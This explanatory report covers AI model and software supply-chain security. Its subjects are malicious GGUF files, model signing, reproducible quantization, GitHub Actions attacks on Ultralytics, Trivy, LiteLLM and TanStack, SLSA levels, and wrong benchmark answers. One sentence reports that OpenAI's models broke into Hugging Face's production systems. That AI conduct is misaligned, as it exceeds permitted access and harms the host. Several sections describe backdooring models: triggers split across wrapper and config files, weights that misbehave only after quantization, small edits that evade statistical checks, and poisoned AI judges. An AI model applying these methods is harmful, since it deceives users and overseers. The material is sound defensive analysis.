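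Hugging Face was in the best position to run such a search. Fogel and colleagues had warned it and the makers of LM Studio, a program for running models locally, about the problem before publishing, but neither committed to a fix. By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five malicious repositories. KIberblick found a copy of one still available on Ollama, another service for sharing models, where it had 173 downloads. KIberblick could identify the copy without downloading it because Ollama listed the same SHA-256 hash as Düzgün's report.

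### Signing all or part of a release

A publisher using the model-signing method from Sigstore and its partners signs a manifest of the file hashes in a release. The common format, the OpenSSF Model Signing specification, accepts both Sigstore's account-based signatures and ordinary keys. If EleutherAI had signed GPT-J-6B, nobody else could have produced a valid EleutherAI signature for the altered weights.

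A publisher's signature would also help if an intruder changed files on the hub itself. This is a realistic concern because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's production systems in July 2026, as Mascellino notes.

Adoption of signing is uneven. According to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026), NVIDIA signs every model it publishes in NGC, its own catalogue. By contrast, Fogel and colleagues describe GGUF files as circulating without signatures or records of how they were made. As long as unsigned files are normal, a downloader can learn very little from a missing signature. A user who rejected every unsigned GGUF file would have avoided the five malicious repositories but also given up most of the harmless ones.

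A signature also protects only the files listed in its manifest. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) argue in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* that developers routinely verify weights but leave the surrounding text files unprotected. These include configuration files and wrappers (code that prepares prompts and formats answers). An attacker can alter these files to change what users see, and a signature that covers only the weights will remain valid.

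Their experiment, which used 15 language and vision models, split the attack between two files. A wrapper contained a hidden marker, and a configuration file contained values computed from that marker and from the wrapper. The wrapper changed the model's answer, for example by adding text at the start, only when both matched. An inspector could easily find the condition if it was all in one file, but neither file looked suspicious once it was divided, so an inspector who approved each one separately would have missed the attack. Clarke and colleagues' poisoned and clean datasets presented a similar problem, since neither supplier had reason to test the mixture.

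The attack is less practical because it needs a secret key that isn't in either file, and somebody has to supply this key when the system runs. A stranger who downloaded only the two files would get a normal model. The danger is greater when the attacker helps to set up the system, but such a person could often do harm in simpler ways.

Signing the wrapper and configuration along with the weights would reveal any change someone else made after release. Signing wouldn't help if the publisher had written the hidden condition, because the publisher would sign that too.

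### Converted copies

Even a signature over a complete release may not cover the file that people run. A model with seven billion parameters takes up about 14 GB at 16 bits per weight, too much for many home computers, but about 3.5 GB at four bits. Developers usually sign and publish the large version, and volunteers convert it to GGUF. The conversion changes nearly every byte, so users can't check the developer's signature against the result.

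The volunteer could sign the converted copy. Liu and Tsai point out that the signature would show who made the copy but not whether the conversion was faithful, since a dishonest converter could sign a tampered file just as easily. The best evidence of a faithful conversion would be repeating it and getting the same file. Liu and Tsai tested whether outsiders can do this.

They describe the converted file Q as the output of a function:

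Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

Here W is the original weights, and θ is the recipe, which sets the precision of each part of the model. C is calibration data, which measures how much each weight matters when the model processes sample text. M covers the other components, including the chat template, and E is the environment, meaning the version of the conversion software and how it was compiled. Anyone repeating the conversion needs all five.

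Liu and Tsai took the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories in August 2026 and excluded two that had no GGUF weights. Under Liu and Tsai's rules, none of the remaining 198 recorded enough to repeat the conversion. For 148 of them, an outsider could obtain the original weights and any calibration data, but none recorded the full environment. Only 19 model cards gave the version of llama.cpp, the usual conversion software.

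The score of 0 out of 198 makes the problem look worse than it is. GGUF has no standard field for the environment, so even a conscientious volunteer would have failed unless they described it on the model card. A patient outsider might still be able to reproduce the files by trying likely environments until one worked.

Liu and Tsai therefore tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories, all by a volunteer who discloses more than most. Using only the model cards, they reproduced one file exactly. After supplying two missing settings, they reproduced seven on an ordinary x86 processor and five on an Arm processor.

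One setting missing from the cards was the recipe, which gives the precision of each part of a model. The cards named a standard format, but the volunteer had kept some parts of the models at higher precision than that format specifies. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce all 23 versions of one model that the volunteer had published. They reproduced none from the format's name alone, and all 23 after copying the recipe from each file's header.

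The other setting concerned rounding. A GGUF file typically stores a scale for each small block of weights and a short whole number for each weight. With a scale of 0.05, the file might store a weight of 0.31 as 6, which a program later converts back to 6 × 0.05 = 0.30. The conversion software searches for the scale that gives the smallest error. Some processors can combine a multiplication and an addition so that they round once instead of twice. To three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 is 0.01 with two roundings and 0.0088 with one. When two scales are almost equally good, a difference like this can change which one the software picks.

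By default, llama.cpp produced different files on the two types of processor for three of the four formats that Liu and Tsai compared. Turning off the combined operation made the files match across processors in all four formats. In the one model they tested for quality, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. As of September 2026, llama.cpp's developers had not made this setting the default.

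The eighth file came from an older version of the software that adapts itself to the processor it is compiled on. Liu and Tsai never found the right environment, and in their best attempt only 170 of the file's 339 blocks of weights matched. They also could not exactly reproduce one model's calibration data from the same sample text. Their values typically differed from the published ones by about 0.005%, yet using them changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks. A volunteer who wants others to check a conversion therefore has to publish the exact calibration file.

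The seven successes show that a few small additions to the record could make many new conversions checkable. Liu and Tsai chose repositories with unusually good documentation, though, so these results can't be used to estimate how often outsiders could reproduce GGUF files in general.

### What repeating a conversion can catch

What a match or mismatch means depends on where the flaw entered. Liu and Tsai separate four cases:

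| Situation | What repeating the conversion shows |
|---|---|
| A dishonest converter, when all honest attempts give the same file | Any mismatch reveals that the file is not the declared conversion |
| A dishonest converter, when honest attempts can differ | A mismatch may be innocent, and statistical tests catch only some tampering |
| An accurate conversion with harmful calibration data | The files match, and the record identifies the data without showing whether it is safe |
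| An accurate conversion of malicious original weights | The files match |

Comparing hashes is mainly meant to catch a dishonest converter. Changing a single weight produces a different hash if honest conversions always match, but if they can differ, the converter can hide changes among those differences. Liu and Tsai estimated that about two million small random edits to a model with 1.5 billion parameters could pass as ordinary rounding differences.

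A few well-chosen edits can affect a model more than millions of random ones. By slightly changing the numbers for one word, Liu and Tsai made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical tests detected the change. The same approach worked on a second prompt and failed on a third. They therefore recommend exact comparison over statistical tests.

Repeating the whole conversion would be simpler than checking part of the file, and it would catch every change. A model with seven billion parameters has about 27 million groups of 256 weights. If a converter had altered 100 of those groups, an inspector would have to recompute about 810,000 groups chosen at random for a 95% chance of finding an altered one.

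Most users won't repeat a conversion themselves, so Liu and Tsai propose sharing the work. The converter would sign a manifest with the hash of the original weights, the recipe, the calibration data, the other components and the environment. Independent volunteers would repeat the conversion and publish their results in a public log, like Sigstore's Rekor, for users to consult. The idea comes from reproducible builds of ordinary software.

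This scheme might not have stopped the November attacks. In their trial, Liu and Tsai compared only the weights, because the conversion software writes local file names into the rest of the file. A poisoned template or an appended program would have passed that comparison. Comparing complete files, while ignoring differences in file names, would reveal appended data, but it would reveal a poisoned template only if the manifest listed a different one. If the converter had declared the poisoned template in the manifest, everyone who repeated the conversion would get the same poisoned file, and someone would still have to read the template to find the problem.

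Malicious original weights are the hardest case in the table. Liu and Tsai cite *Mind the Gap*, a 2025 paper on models that behave normally at full precision and misbehave only after conversion to GGUF. A malicious developer could sign such a model, an honest volunteer could convert it, and every repetition of the conversion would match. Liu and Tsai briefly tried to reproduce the attack on a small model and failed, so it may not be easy to carry out. But a safety test of the full-precision model could miss the attack, so a user who plans to run the four-bit copy has good reason to test that copy.

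## Valid build records on malicious packages: Ultralytics, Trivy and TanStack

GGUF files rarely come with a record of how they were made, but such records are becoming common for software packages. A Python or JavaScript package can now carry an attestation that identifies its source repository and the automated process that built it. Attackers have still published malicious versions of well-known packages, including a popular AI library, with valid attestations.

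Most of these attacks exploited GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for software projects. A project's maintainers write a workflow, which lists steps and the events that trigger them. One workflow might test every proposed change, and another might build and publish each release. GitHub runs the steps on a machine called a runner. To save time, a workflow can store downloaded components in a cache for later runs to reuse.

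### Ultralytics: two releases with attestations and two without

Ultralytics makes a Python library for recognising objects in images. In December 2024, attackers published four versions of it containing a cryptocurrency miner, a program that uses the victim's computer to earn digital money for someone else. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* shows that they used one method for versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 and another for 8.3.45 and 8.3.46.

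According to Wiz's *Ultralytics AI Library Hacked via GitHub for Cryptomining*, the attack began on 4 December, when a GitHub user opened two strange-looking pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, and on most public projects anyone with an account can open one. These two exploited a flaw in a workflow that ran automatically on proposals from strangers, which let the attacker poison the build cache. When the maintainers released version 8.3.41, their own workflow reused the poisoned files and built the miner into the package. They soon published another release as a fix, but it also contained the miner.

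Ultralytics versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 both had valid attestations listing the correct repository and workflow. The signing system depended on the workflow building only what the maintainers intended, and it could not detect that some of the cached files came from an outsider.

The attacker uploaded versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's workflow, so they had no attestations. Ultralytics had adopted Trusted Publishing, a system in which PyPI accepts an upload if GitHub confirms that it comes from the project's own workflow. This permission is short-lived, so anyone who steals it has little time to use it. But the workflow still had access to an older upload token, which worked like a password and never expired on its own, and the attacker used that token for both uploads.

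The company's chief executive, Glenn Jocher, said the attack "bypassed PyPI provenance signing", according to Socket, a software security company. Socket also quotes a reply from William Woodruff of Trail of Bits, which had helped to build PyPI's attestation system. He said the provenance step "was not bypassed", because the workflow had produced valid attestations and PyPI had verified them. Woodruff was right about versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42. Jocher's description fits the other two releases better, since the attacker uploaded them without any attestation, although PyPI did not require one.

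The attestations saved investigators a lot of work, though they didn't protect anyone who installed 8.3.41. PyPI's staff could see that the release had come through the normal workflow, which ruled out a stolen upload token, so the malicious code must have entered through the source repository or during the build. The attestation also gave the exact version of the source code and a signed time, which Woodruff used to corroborate the theory that someone had poisoned the cache. Versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 had no attestations and no matching activity in the repository, which pointed to a stolen token.

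A missing attestation can be stronger evidence than a valid one. Suppose, using invented figures, that one release in 1,000 is malicious, that half of the malicious releases lack an attestation because the attacker used a stolen token, and that 1% of legitimate releases lack one by accident. Out of 100,000 releases, 50 malicious and 999 legitimate ones would have no attestation, so a release without one would have about a 4.8% chance of being malicious, up from 0.1%. A valid attestation would only lower the chance from 0.1% to about 0.05%. A missing attestation is useful evidence only if the project normally provides attestations and someone checks for them. PyPI noted after the attack that installation tools did not yet compare a release's provenance with what users should expect.

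### Trivy: a compromised scanner

Trivy is a free program that scans software for known vulnerabilities. AIBoMGen uses it to check its training containers. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of Trivy itself. Its maintainers at Aqua Security give this sequence in Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026):

- **Late February:** Attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's GitHub Actions setup and stole a privileged access token.
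- **1 March:** The Trivy team disclosed the theft and replaced its credentials, but missed some that the attackers could still use.
- **19 March:** The attackers published a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4, and altered two add-ons that other projects use to run Trivy in their workflows.
- **22 March:** The attackers, who had regained access, published two more malicious versions as container images.

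*Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* (Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, 2026) traces the first theft to a workflow trigger called pull_request_target. When a stranger proposes a change, this trigger starts a workflow that runs with the project's own privileges. This is convenient for harmless jobs such as adding labels, but dangerous if the workflow also runs the stranger's code.

The attackers altered the add-ons without issuing new version numbers. A version number on GitHub is usually a tag, a movable label for a commit (a saved state of the code, identified by a hash). The attackers moved 76 of the 77 tags on the main add-on to malicious commits. They also copied each original commit's author, dates and description so the history looked normal. A project that had used version 0.33.0 for months began receiving malware under the same number. Projects that specified the commit's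 hash instead of the tag still received the original code.

GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the poisoned tags. Aqua Security suggests the attackers may have moved the tags before publishing the releases as immutable. If so, the badge was accurate, but immutability prevented the malicious version from being changed back.

Roughly the first half of the 204-line malicious script in the add-ons stole passwords, keys and other credentials from the machine. The rest ran the ordinary Trivy scan, so users saw the output they expected. The Trivy team reports containing the attack at about 20:38 UTC on 19 March, around three hours after it began. But the team advises treating any use of the main add-on up to 05:40 the next morning as potentially compromised, so some users remained at risk for about nine hours longer.

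### Scan results from before and during the attack

The attack probably did not affect the reliability of Trivy scans run before 19 March. The attackers had access from late February, but Aqua Security lists no malicious releases before 19 March and considers versions 0.69.2 and 0.69.3 safe.

A scan run during the attack is harder to interpret. If Trivy found no vulnerabilities in a company's container that evening, the result may well be correct, because the genuine scan still ran. But the company has less reason to trust it, because the attackers controlled part of the program that produced it. Even if the report is correct, the scanner may have stolen passwords from the machine it ran on.

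If the company kept the container, it can repeat the scan with a safe version, but it first has to know which results to repeat. It could separate good runs from bad ones exactly if the record included the add-on's commit hash. The version number alone isn't enough, because the 0.33.0 tag pointed to different code on 18 March and on the evening of 19 March.

Repeating the scan wouldn't undo a theft of credentials. If a platform like AIBoMGen had run the compromised scanner on a machine that could reach its signing key, the attackers could have used that key to sign false bills of materials. Customers would have had reason to doubt every record signed with the key after the theft, including records unrelated to Trivy.

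### LiteLLM: credentials lost during a security scan

Such a theft did happen at LiteLLM, a library that gives programs one interface to models from many companies. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) report in *Security Townhall Updates* that their company's automated build ran Trivy to check for vulnerabilities. The build didn't specify a fixed version of Trivy, so it used a compromised one. All the steps shared one environment, which also contained the long-lived credentials for publishing releases. The compromised scanner could read those credentials, and the company believes the attackers obtained them this way.

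On 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI. Both contained code that stole credentials. The official source code on GitHub remained clean, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack. A missing attestation probably wouldn't have either. LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishing only after the incident, so its normal releases presumably had no attestations.

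LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the packages were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI runs the repository and separates the time before the first report from the time it then took to respond. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, but, as on Hugging Face, the number of downloads is not the number of people who downloaded them.

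That total comes to about 780 downloads a minute. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, so PyPI estimates that 40–50% of installations used the newest version available. The rest were presumably set to use a particular older version and so avoided the malware. LiteLLM's own container image was also safe because its build specified fixed versions of its components.

Thirteen users reported the package to PyPI. *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how one of them, Callum McMahon, used the AI model Claude to examine a fresh download in an isolated container and confirm that it was malicious. LiteLLM then checked the previous 20 versions on PyPI by hashing each file, searching it for known signs of the attack and comparing its contents with the corresponding source code.

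PyPI recommends that people who install packages use a lock file and a waiting period. A lock file lists the exact version and hash of every package, so that a new release can't be installed unnoticed. A waiting period blocks recent releases, such as any package less than three days old. A three-day wait would have kept out both malicious versions of LiteLLM. Aqua Security's commercial product escaped the Trivy attack because the company adopts new versions of the free scanner only after a delay and a security review. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, unless users make an exception for them. It doesn't help if a flaw goes unnoticed for longer than the wait, and a lock file doesn't help if the version it lists was already malicious.

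### TanStack: 84 malicious versions in six minutes

TanStack is a family of JavaScript libraries for building web applications. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm, the main public repository for JavaScript. TanStack's *Postmortem* puts all of them between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC. The SLSA project describes an attack in three stages:

1. **A stranger's code ran with TanStack's privileges.** TanStack had a workflow that measured how each proposed change would affect the size of its packages. It used the same risky trigger as the Trivy workflow. The attacker opened a pull request, and the workflow ran the attacker's code.
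2. **The code poisoned the cache.** It stored altered components under the label that TanStack's release workflow would look for. The attacker then removed the changes from the pull request and closed it, but the altered components stayed in the cache.
3. **The release workflow ran the altered components.** Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated and legitimate fix, which started the release workflow. The malicious code took a short-lived credential from the runner's memory and used it to publish packages as TanStack.

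The attestations on the malicious packages had valid signatures and listed the correct repository, workflow and branch. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) confirms that the attacker had not modified the release workflow. A customer who accepted only packages from this workflow would have accepted all 84.

Whoever wrote the package-size workflow saw part of the danger and tried to give the stranger's code read-only access. But GitHub saves caches with a separate credential that this restriction doesn't affect. Security researcher Adnan Khan had documented this type of attack in 2024. After the Ultralytics attack, 17 months before TanStack's, PyPI had also warned Python developers against both the trigger and shared caches in release workflows. TanStack acknowledges it had never audited its use of the trigger.

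GitHub could also have prevented the attack by keeping caches from untrusted runs separate. *GitHub Actions is the weakest link* (2026) compares a series of incidents and finds that a few features of the service recur, including this trigger and a cache shared across trust boundaries without warning. Each feature works as GitHub designed it, so every project has to find and avoid the dangerous combinations itself.

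### Spread to other companies

The malicious TanStack packages stole credentials from the machines of people who installed them. They also looked for other packages that each victim maintained and published infected versions of those. The SLSA project counts more than 170 packages in the wider attack. When TanStack published its account, it didn't know how many people had downloaded its own malicious versions. It couldn't remove most of those versions itself, because npm doesn't let maintainers withdraw a package that other packages depend on. Waiting for npm to act delayed their removal by hours.

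Mistral AI, a French developer of language models, was among the victims. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) traces the incident to a developer's infected device. The attack led to malicious versions of the libraries that customers use to connect to its models. The malicious code in the JavaScript versions had no effect because it tried to run a file that didn't exist. Version 2.4.6 of the Python library stole credentials from Linux computers as soon as a program loaded it. That version stayed on PyPI for about three hours.

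The build records for TanStack had looked normal, but version 2.4.6 of Mistral AI's Python library was missing the records it should have had. According to GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026), the project's repository had no commit, tag or release run for that version, and the upload had bypassed Trusted Publishing. An installation tool that checked that this project's releases came through its usual workflow could have rejected the package immediately.

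The attack also appears to have reached Guardrails AI, a library that checks the output of language models for unsafe or badly structured answers. NVD's *CVE-2026-45758* records that an attacker published a malicious version, 0.10.1, on the evening of 11 May, California time, and that security researchers identified it within about two hours. Gurucul's *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package* cites the maintainers' explanation that someone stole an employee's GitHub token and used it to get the project's publishing credentials. That account doesn't establish how the token was stolen, but the malicious code downloaded its main program from a domain that Mistral AI links to the TanStack attack, and the program had the same file name as the one used against Mistral AI's customers.

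The Guardrails AI maintainers saw no requests to their own servers from the malicious version and no sign that anyone had taken user data through their systems. These findings don't show that users' computers were safe, because the malicious code contacted the attacker's domain instead. An application using version 0.10.1 to monitor a model could have kept checking the model's answers while the same package ran the attacker's program.

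Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, first ran the malicious code on its machines at 19:21 UTC, within a minute of the first TanStack releases. According to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), the company replaced the stolen credentials but missed one. Three days later, an attacker used that credential to start copying the company's private code, and then demanded a ransom, which the company refused to pay. An outside investigation found no evidence that anyone had altered the software Grafana Labs delivers to users.

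### Whether SLSA Level 3 failed

TanStack's attestations used the SLSA format for build records. Ashish Kurmi of StepSecurity, a security company that detected the attack early, wrote that the malicious packages had valid "SLSA Build Level 3" attestations, and called this the first documented case of an npm worm producing validly attested packages (Kurmi, 2026). Other reports, such as Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*, repeated the Level 3 claim. Readers could reasonably conclude that attackers had beaten the strictest level of the standard.

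The SLSA project disagrees. It accepts that the signatures were valid, but argues that the system behind them met only Level 2. SLSA's *Build* defines the levels as follows:

| Level | Main requirement | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | A record of how the producer built the package | Mistakes, but anyone can easily forge the record |
| 2 | A hosted build platform that generates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
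| 3 | A hardened platform that isolates builds and keeps signing secrets away from them | Tampering during the build |

Level 2 would reveal tampering with a finished TanStack package on its way to a customer. It would also stop a stranger without access to TanStack's workflow from passing off a package as a product of its repository. But Level 2 doesn't require the platform to stop one run from affecting another, and the attacker relied on being able to affect a later run. The runner that built the release took its components from a cache that an earlier run had filled.

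Level 3 requires build isolation, so separate runs can't influence one another, even within the same project. This rules out a cache that one run can poison for another. Level 3 also forbids giving the build's own steps access to the secrets that sign the record. On a platform that met these requirements, the stranger's code could still have run in the package-size workflow, but the release workflow would not have reused its files, so the malicious code could not have reached the publishing credential this way.

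The SLSA project has an interest in defending its own standard, but the standard's text supports its argument. An earlier version of the specification already made isolation one of a build platform's two main duties, so the requirement wasn't a response to the attack. Kurmi was therefore wrong about the SLSA level, but right that the packages were malicious and their attestations valid.

The confusion is still a practical problem. An attestation identifies the platform that built a package, but the reader has to find out separately whether that platform isolates its builds. If security companies and journalists got this wrong, ordinary users probably would too. GitHub offers a way to reach Level 3, but developers have to run their builds through a shared workflow they don't write themselves. As the SLSA project points out, users then have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

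### What Level 3 still can't show

A Level 3 record is good evidence that a platform faithfully built a package from particular source code, but not that the source code was harmless. If the attacker had disguised the malware as a useful feature and a TanStack maintainer had accepted it after a hasty review, even a perfectly isolated platform would have built the malware into the package and produced a correct Level 3 record.

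The same would happen if the malware came from another package that the build legitimately included. Level 3 also doesn't cover whether a project's workflows start under safe conditions or have more privileges than they need. TanStack's package-size workflow could have kept its risky trigger on a Level 3 platform, and an attacker might have used it to steal another credential, as happened with Trivy.

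SLSA has a separate set of levels for source code, with records of who proposed a change and whether anyone reviewed it. These records could help against a malicious change that bypasses review. They would have done little against the TanStack attack, because the malicious code never entered the main branch and the two changes that started the release runs were genuine fixes by real contributors. The SLSA project also suggests independent rebuilds, and signed summaries from a verifier who has checked several kinds of evidence.

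### The failed runs

The malicious code broke TanStack's automated tests, so GitHub marked both release runs as failed and skipped the step that normally publishes the packages. However, the malicious code had already obtained the credential and published them itself. GitHub's log correctly showed that the official publishing step had not run, while npm correctly showed 84 new versions with attestations from the release workflow. Anyone who compared the two that day would have seen that something was wrong, but standard verification tools don't check whether a run succeeded.

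TanStack had no alerts for its releases and learned of the attack from outside researchers. It says detection took about 20 minutes, but in its timeline the first public report came at around 19:50, nearly half an hour after the first malicious release. The SLSA project estimates that an alert for releases from failed runs could have shortened the exposure by hours. That seems optimistic if the alert went only to the maintainers, since it could have reached them at most about half an hour earlier and they still would have needed npm to remove the packages. An automatic check at npm could have done more by holding back new versions until the run that produced them had succeeded.

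Such a check would catch only attackers whose code also broke the tests, which TanStack considers lucky. If the tests had passed, the release workflow would have continued to its normal publishing step, and both runs could have succeeded.

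## Scores and dashboards built on wrong reference data

Records can also mislead without an attack. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing AI models. A program called a test harness gives each question to the model, compares the reply with a stored reference answer and reports the percentage that match. If the stored answer is wrong, the harness marks a correct reply as a mistake. The percentage of matches is still accurate, but readers usually take it as the percentage of questions the model got right.

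### Label errors in ten common test sets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. A program flagged examples whose label seemed unlikely given a trained model's predictions. Five paid online workers then reviewed each flagged example, or only a random sample of the flagged examples in the largest datasets. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

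The workers confirmed about half of the suspected errors. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The error rate ranged from 0.15% in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to about 10% in QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. It was about 6% in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

When experts checked 1,000 ImageNet photos that the program had not flagged, they judged 16% to be mislabelled, which raised the estimated error rate for the whole test set to nearly 20%. However, in more than half of these cases the given label and another label both fitted the photo, so the 20% includes many labels that are incomplete rather than false.

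Removing the known errors barely changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet models. But on the photos whose labels the workers had corrected, switching to the corrected labels almost reversed the ranking. NASNet, a large model, fell from first place to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last place to first. Part of this reversal comes from the scoring itself, because a prediction that matches the original label can't also match the corrected one. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models had also learned the labellers' consistent errors. People are more likely to mislabel a tiger as a cheetah than as a CD player, so a model can learn to predict the mistake.

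### How wrong labels can reverse a ranking

Suppose a test set has 10,000 photos, of which 500 have the wrong label. Model A identifies 98% of all the photos correctly. Model B identifies 94% of the correctly labelled photos correctly, but it has learned the labellers' mistakes and reproduces all 500 wrong labels.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct replies on the 9,500 correctly labelled photos | 9,310 | 8,930 |
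| Correct replies on the 500 mislabelled photos | 490 | 0 |
| **True accuracy** | **98%** | **89.3%** |
| Replies that match the label on the mislabelled photos | 0 | 500 |
| **Reported score** | **93.1%** | **94.3%** |

Model B wins by 1.2 points although it makes more than five times as many mistakes. (A few of model A's ten mistakes on the mislabelled photos might match the wrong label by chance, but this would add at most 0.1 points.)

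The reversal depends on how many of the errors model B has learned. Let ρ be the share of wrong labels, *a* and *b* the two models' accuracy on correctly labelled photos, and *m* the share of wrong labels that model B reproduces. Model B gets the higher score when

ρ·m > (1 − ρ)(a − b)

With 5% wrong labels and a gap of four points between *a* and *b*, model B has to reproduce more than 76% of the wrong labels to score higher than model A. At the average error rate of 3.3%, it would score lower even if it reproduced all of them. This helps explain why the overall ImageNet ranking was stable. A small share of wrong labels is most likely to change the order of models with close scores, such as the leading ones.

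Knowing the error rate doesn't necessarily make it possible to correct the scores. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a formula for human checkers who sometimes misjudge a model's answers, and it applies equally to a faulty answer key:

r = s·θ + α(1 − θ)

Here *r* is the reported score and θ the true accuracy. The checker accepts a share *s* of the correct answers and a share α of the incorrect ones. Anyone who knows *s* and α can solve for the true accuracy:

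θ = (r − α) / (s − α)

For model A, the labels accept 95% of the correct replies and none of the incorrect ones, so the true accuracy is 0.931 / 0.95, or 98%. For model B, they accept all of the correct replies and 47% of the incorrect ones. If an analyst applied model A's rates to model B, the "corrected" figure would be 99.3%, which is further from the truth than the reported score. The analyst would need separate rates for each model, and could estimate them only by having someone check a sample of that model's replies.

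### Disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Few people can check the answers to expert questions, so errors in them are harder to find than wrong labels on photos, which are usually easy to recognise once someone looks. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presented 2,500 very difficult questions from many academic fields, submitted by specialists around the world. Its reviewers did not have to verify a full solution if doing so would take more than five minutes.

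The organisers later asked other experts to check the answers and reported that the experts disagreed with 15.4% of them. For biology, chemistry and health, the rate was about 18%, or 25% with only one reviewer per question. A disagreement doesn't prove that the stored answer is wrong, since the reviewer may be mistaken. The lower rate with several reviewers suggests that reviewers were mistaken fairly often.

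The way the organisers chose questions probably made the problem worse. They wanted questions that the best models of the time could not answer, so they rejected any that the models got right. But if a question's reference answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the question stays in. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of submitted questions have wrong reference answers, and that models solve 80% of the sound questions but match only 2% of the wrong answers. Out of 1,000 submissions, 190 sound questions and 49 flawed ones would survive. The share of flawed questions would rise from 5% to about 20%, even though the filter worked as intended.

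In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) attempted a full review at the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Experts and AI models first checked every question. Two teams of experts then independently proposed repairs for the flawed ones, and another group made the final decision. The researchers accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Some revisions changed only the explanation that accompanies an answer, which doesn't affect scores.

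One of the revised questions was about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a smaller model draft text that the main model accepts or rejects piece by piece. The question asked how often the main model would accept the draft if the same model did both jobs. The stored answer was just under 100%, because small differences in how the hardware does the two calculations can change the results. The reviewers changed it to 100%, which is correct in theory. An engineer could still defend the original answer for real machines, so even a careful correction can depend on how the reader interprets the question.

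The table shows how the revisions affected the scores of four of the models that Zhai and colleagues tested on the questions without images. The last two columns cover only questions where the reviewers changed the wording or the answer.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
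| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

Scores on the changed questions rose about four times as much as scores on the whole exam. If scores on the unchanged questions stayed the same, this implies the reviewers changed the wording or answer of roughly a quarter of the questions. No model overtook another on the full exam, but GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first on the changed questions.

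The scores may have risen partly because the revised questions are easier to answer, since some of the originals lacked necessary information. The increase may therefore overstate how many correct replies the harness had previously rejected. The reviewers also used AI models to find suspicious questions and suggest repairs, which could have biased the corrections towards answers that such models tend to give. Experts made the final decision, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

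Wrong reference answers also distort measurements of confidence. Researchers often ask a model how sure it is and measure its calibration error, the gap between its stated confidence and how often it is right. When the harness marks a confident and correct reply as wrong, the model looks overconfident. On the full exam, the revisions reduced GPT-5.2's calibration error from 45 to 36.

The exam now also has a smaller version, HLE-Diamond. *AI Model Evaluations*, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, describes it as a refined and updated set of 1,000 questions, including 272 with images. Its scores are not directly comparable with those on the original exam because the mix of questions is different. HLE-Diamond makes up 10% of the company's overall index. If 5% of HLE-Diamond's reference answers were wrong, a model that answered those questions correctly would lose half a point on the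 index, which would matter only when models' scores were close.

### AI models as judges

A harness can't always grade answers by matching their text exactly, because "one half" and "0.5" mean the same thing. Humanity's Last Exam therefore uses another AI model as a judge, as does Artificial Analysis for HLE-Diamond. The judge is also a recording tool, and its verdict becomes part of the score.

Phan and colleagues instructed their judge model to decide only whether the reply matched the stored answer, and not to solve the problem or argue for a different answer. This is sensible, because a judge that used its own answers would add its own mistakes and might favour models that reason similarly. But it also means the judge must ignore wrong reference answers, even those it could detect. A harness could have a second model flag doubtful reference answers for human review and leave the score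 unchanged until a person decides.

Grading software can be faulty even when the reference answers are right. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) updated several tests and their graders. One fix was to a customer-service test whose old grader had misjudged some attempts that went wrong at first but then recovered. The update raised scores slightly and left the rankings largely the same. People can also corrupt a grader deliberately. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *BADJUDGE* that AI judges trained on poisoned data can misreport the quality of the answers they grade.

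### Tests that reject working code

Programming benchmarks may have disputed answers even though a computer can run the code. SWE-bench gives a model real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects and grades each fix with tests that the model can't see. The model passes a task only if every test passes. Some tests check that the model's change hasn't broken anything else. Others check the fix itself, and because they come from the human programmer's original fix, they may depend on details that the bug report never mentioned.

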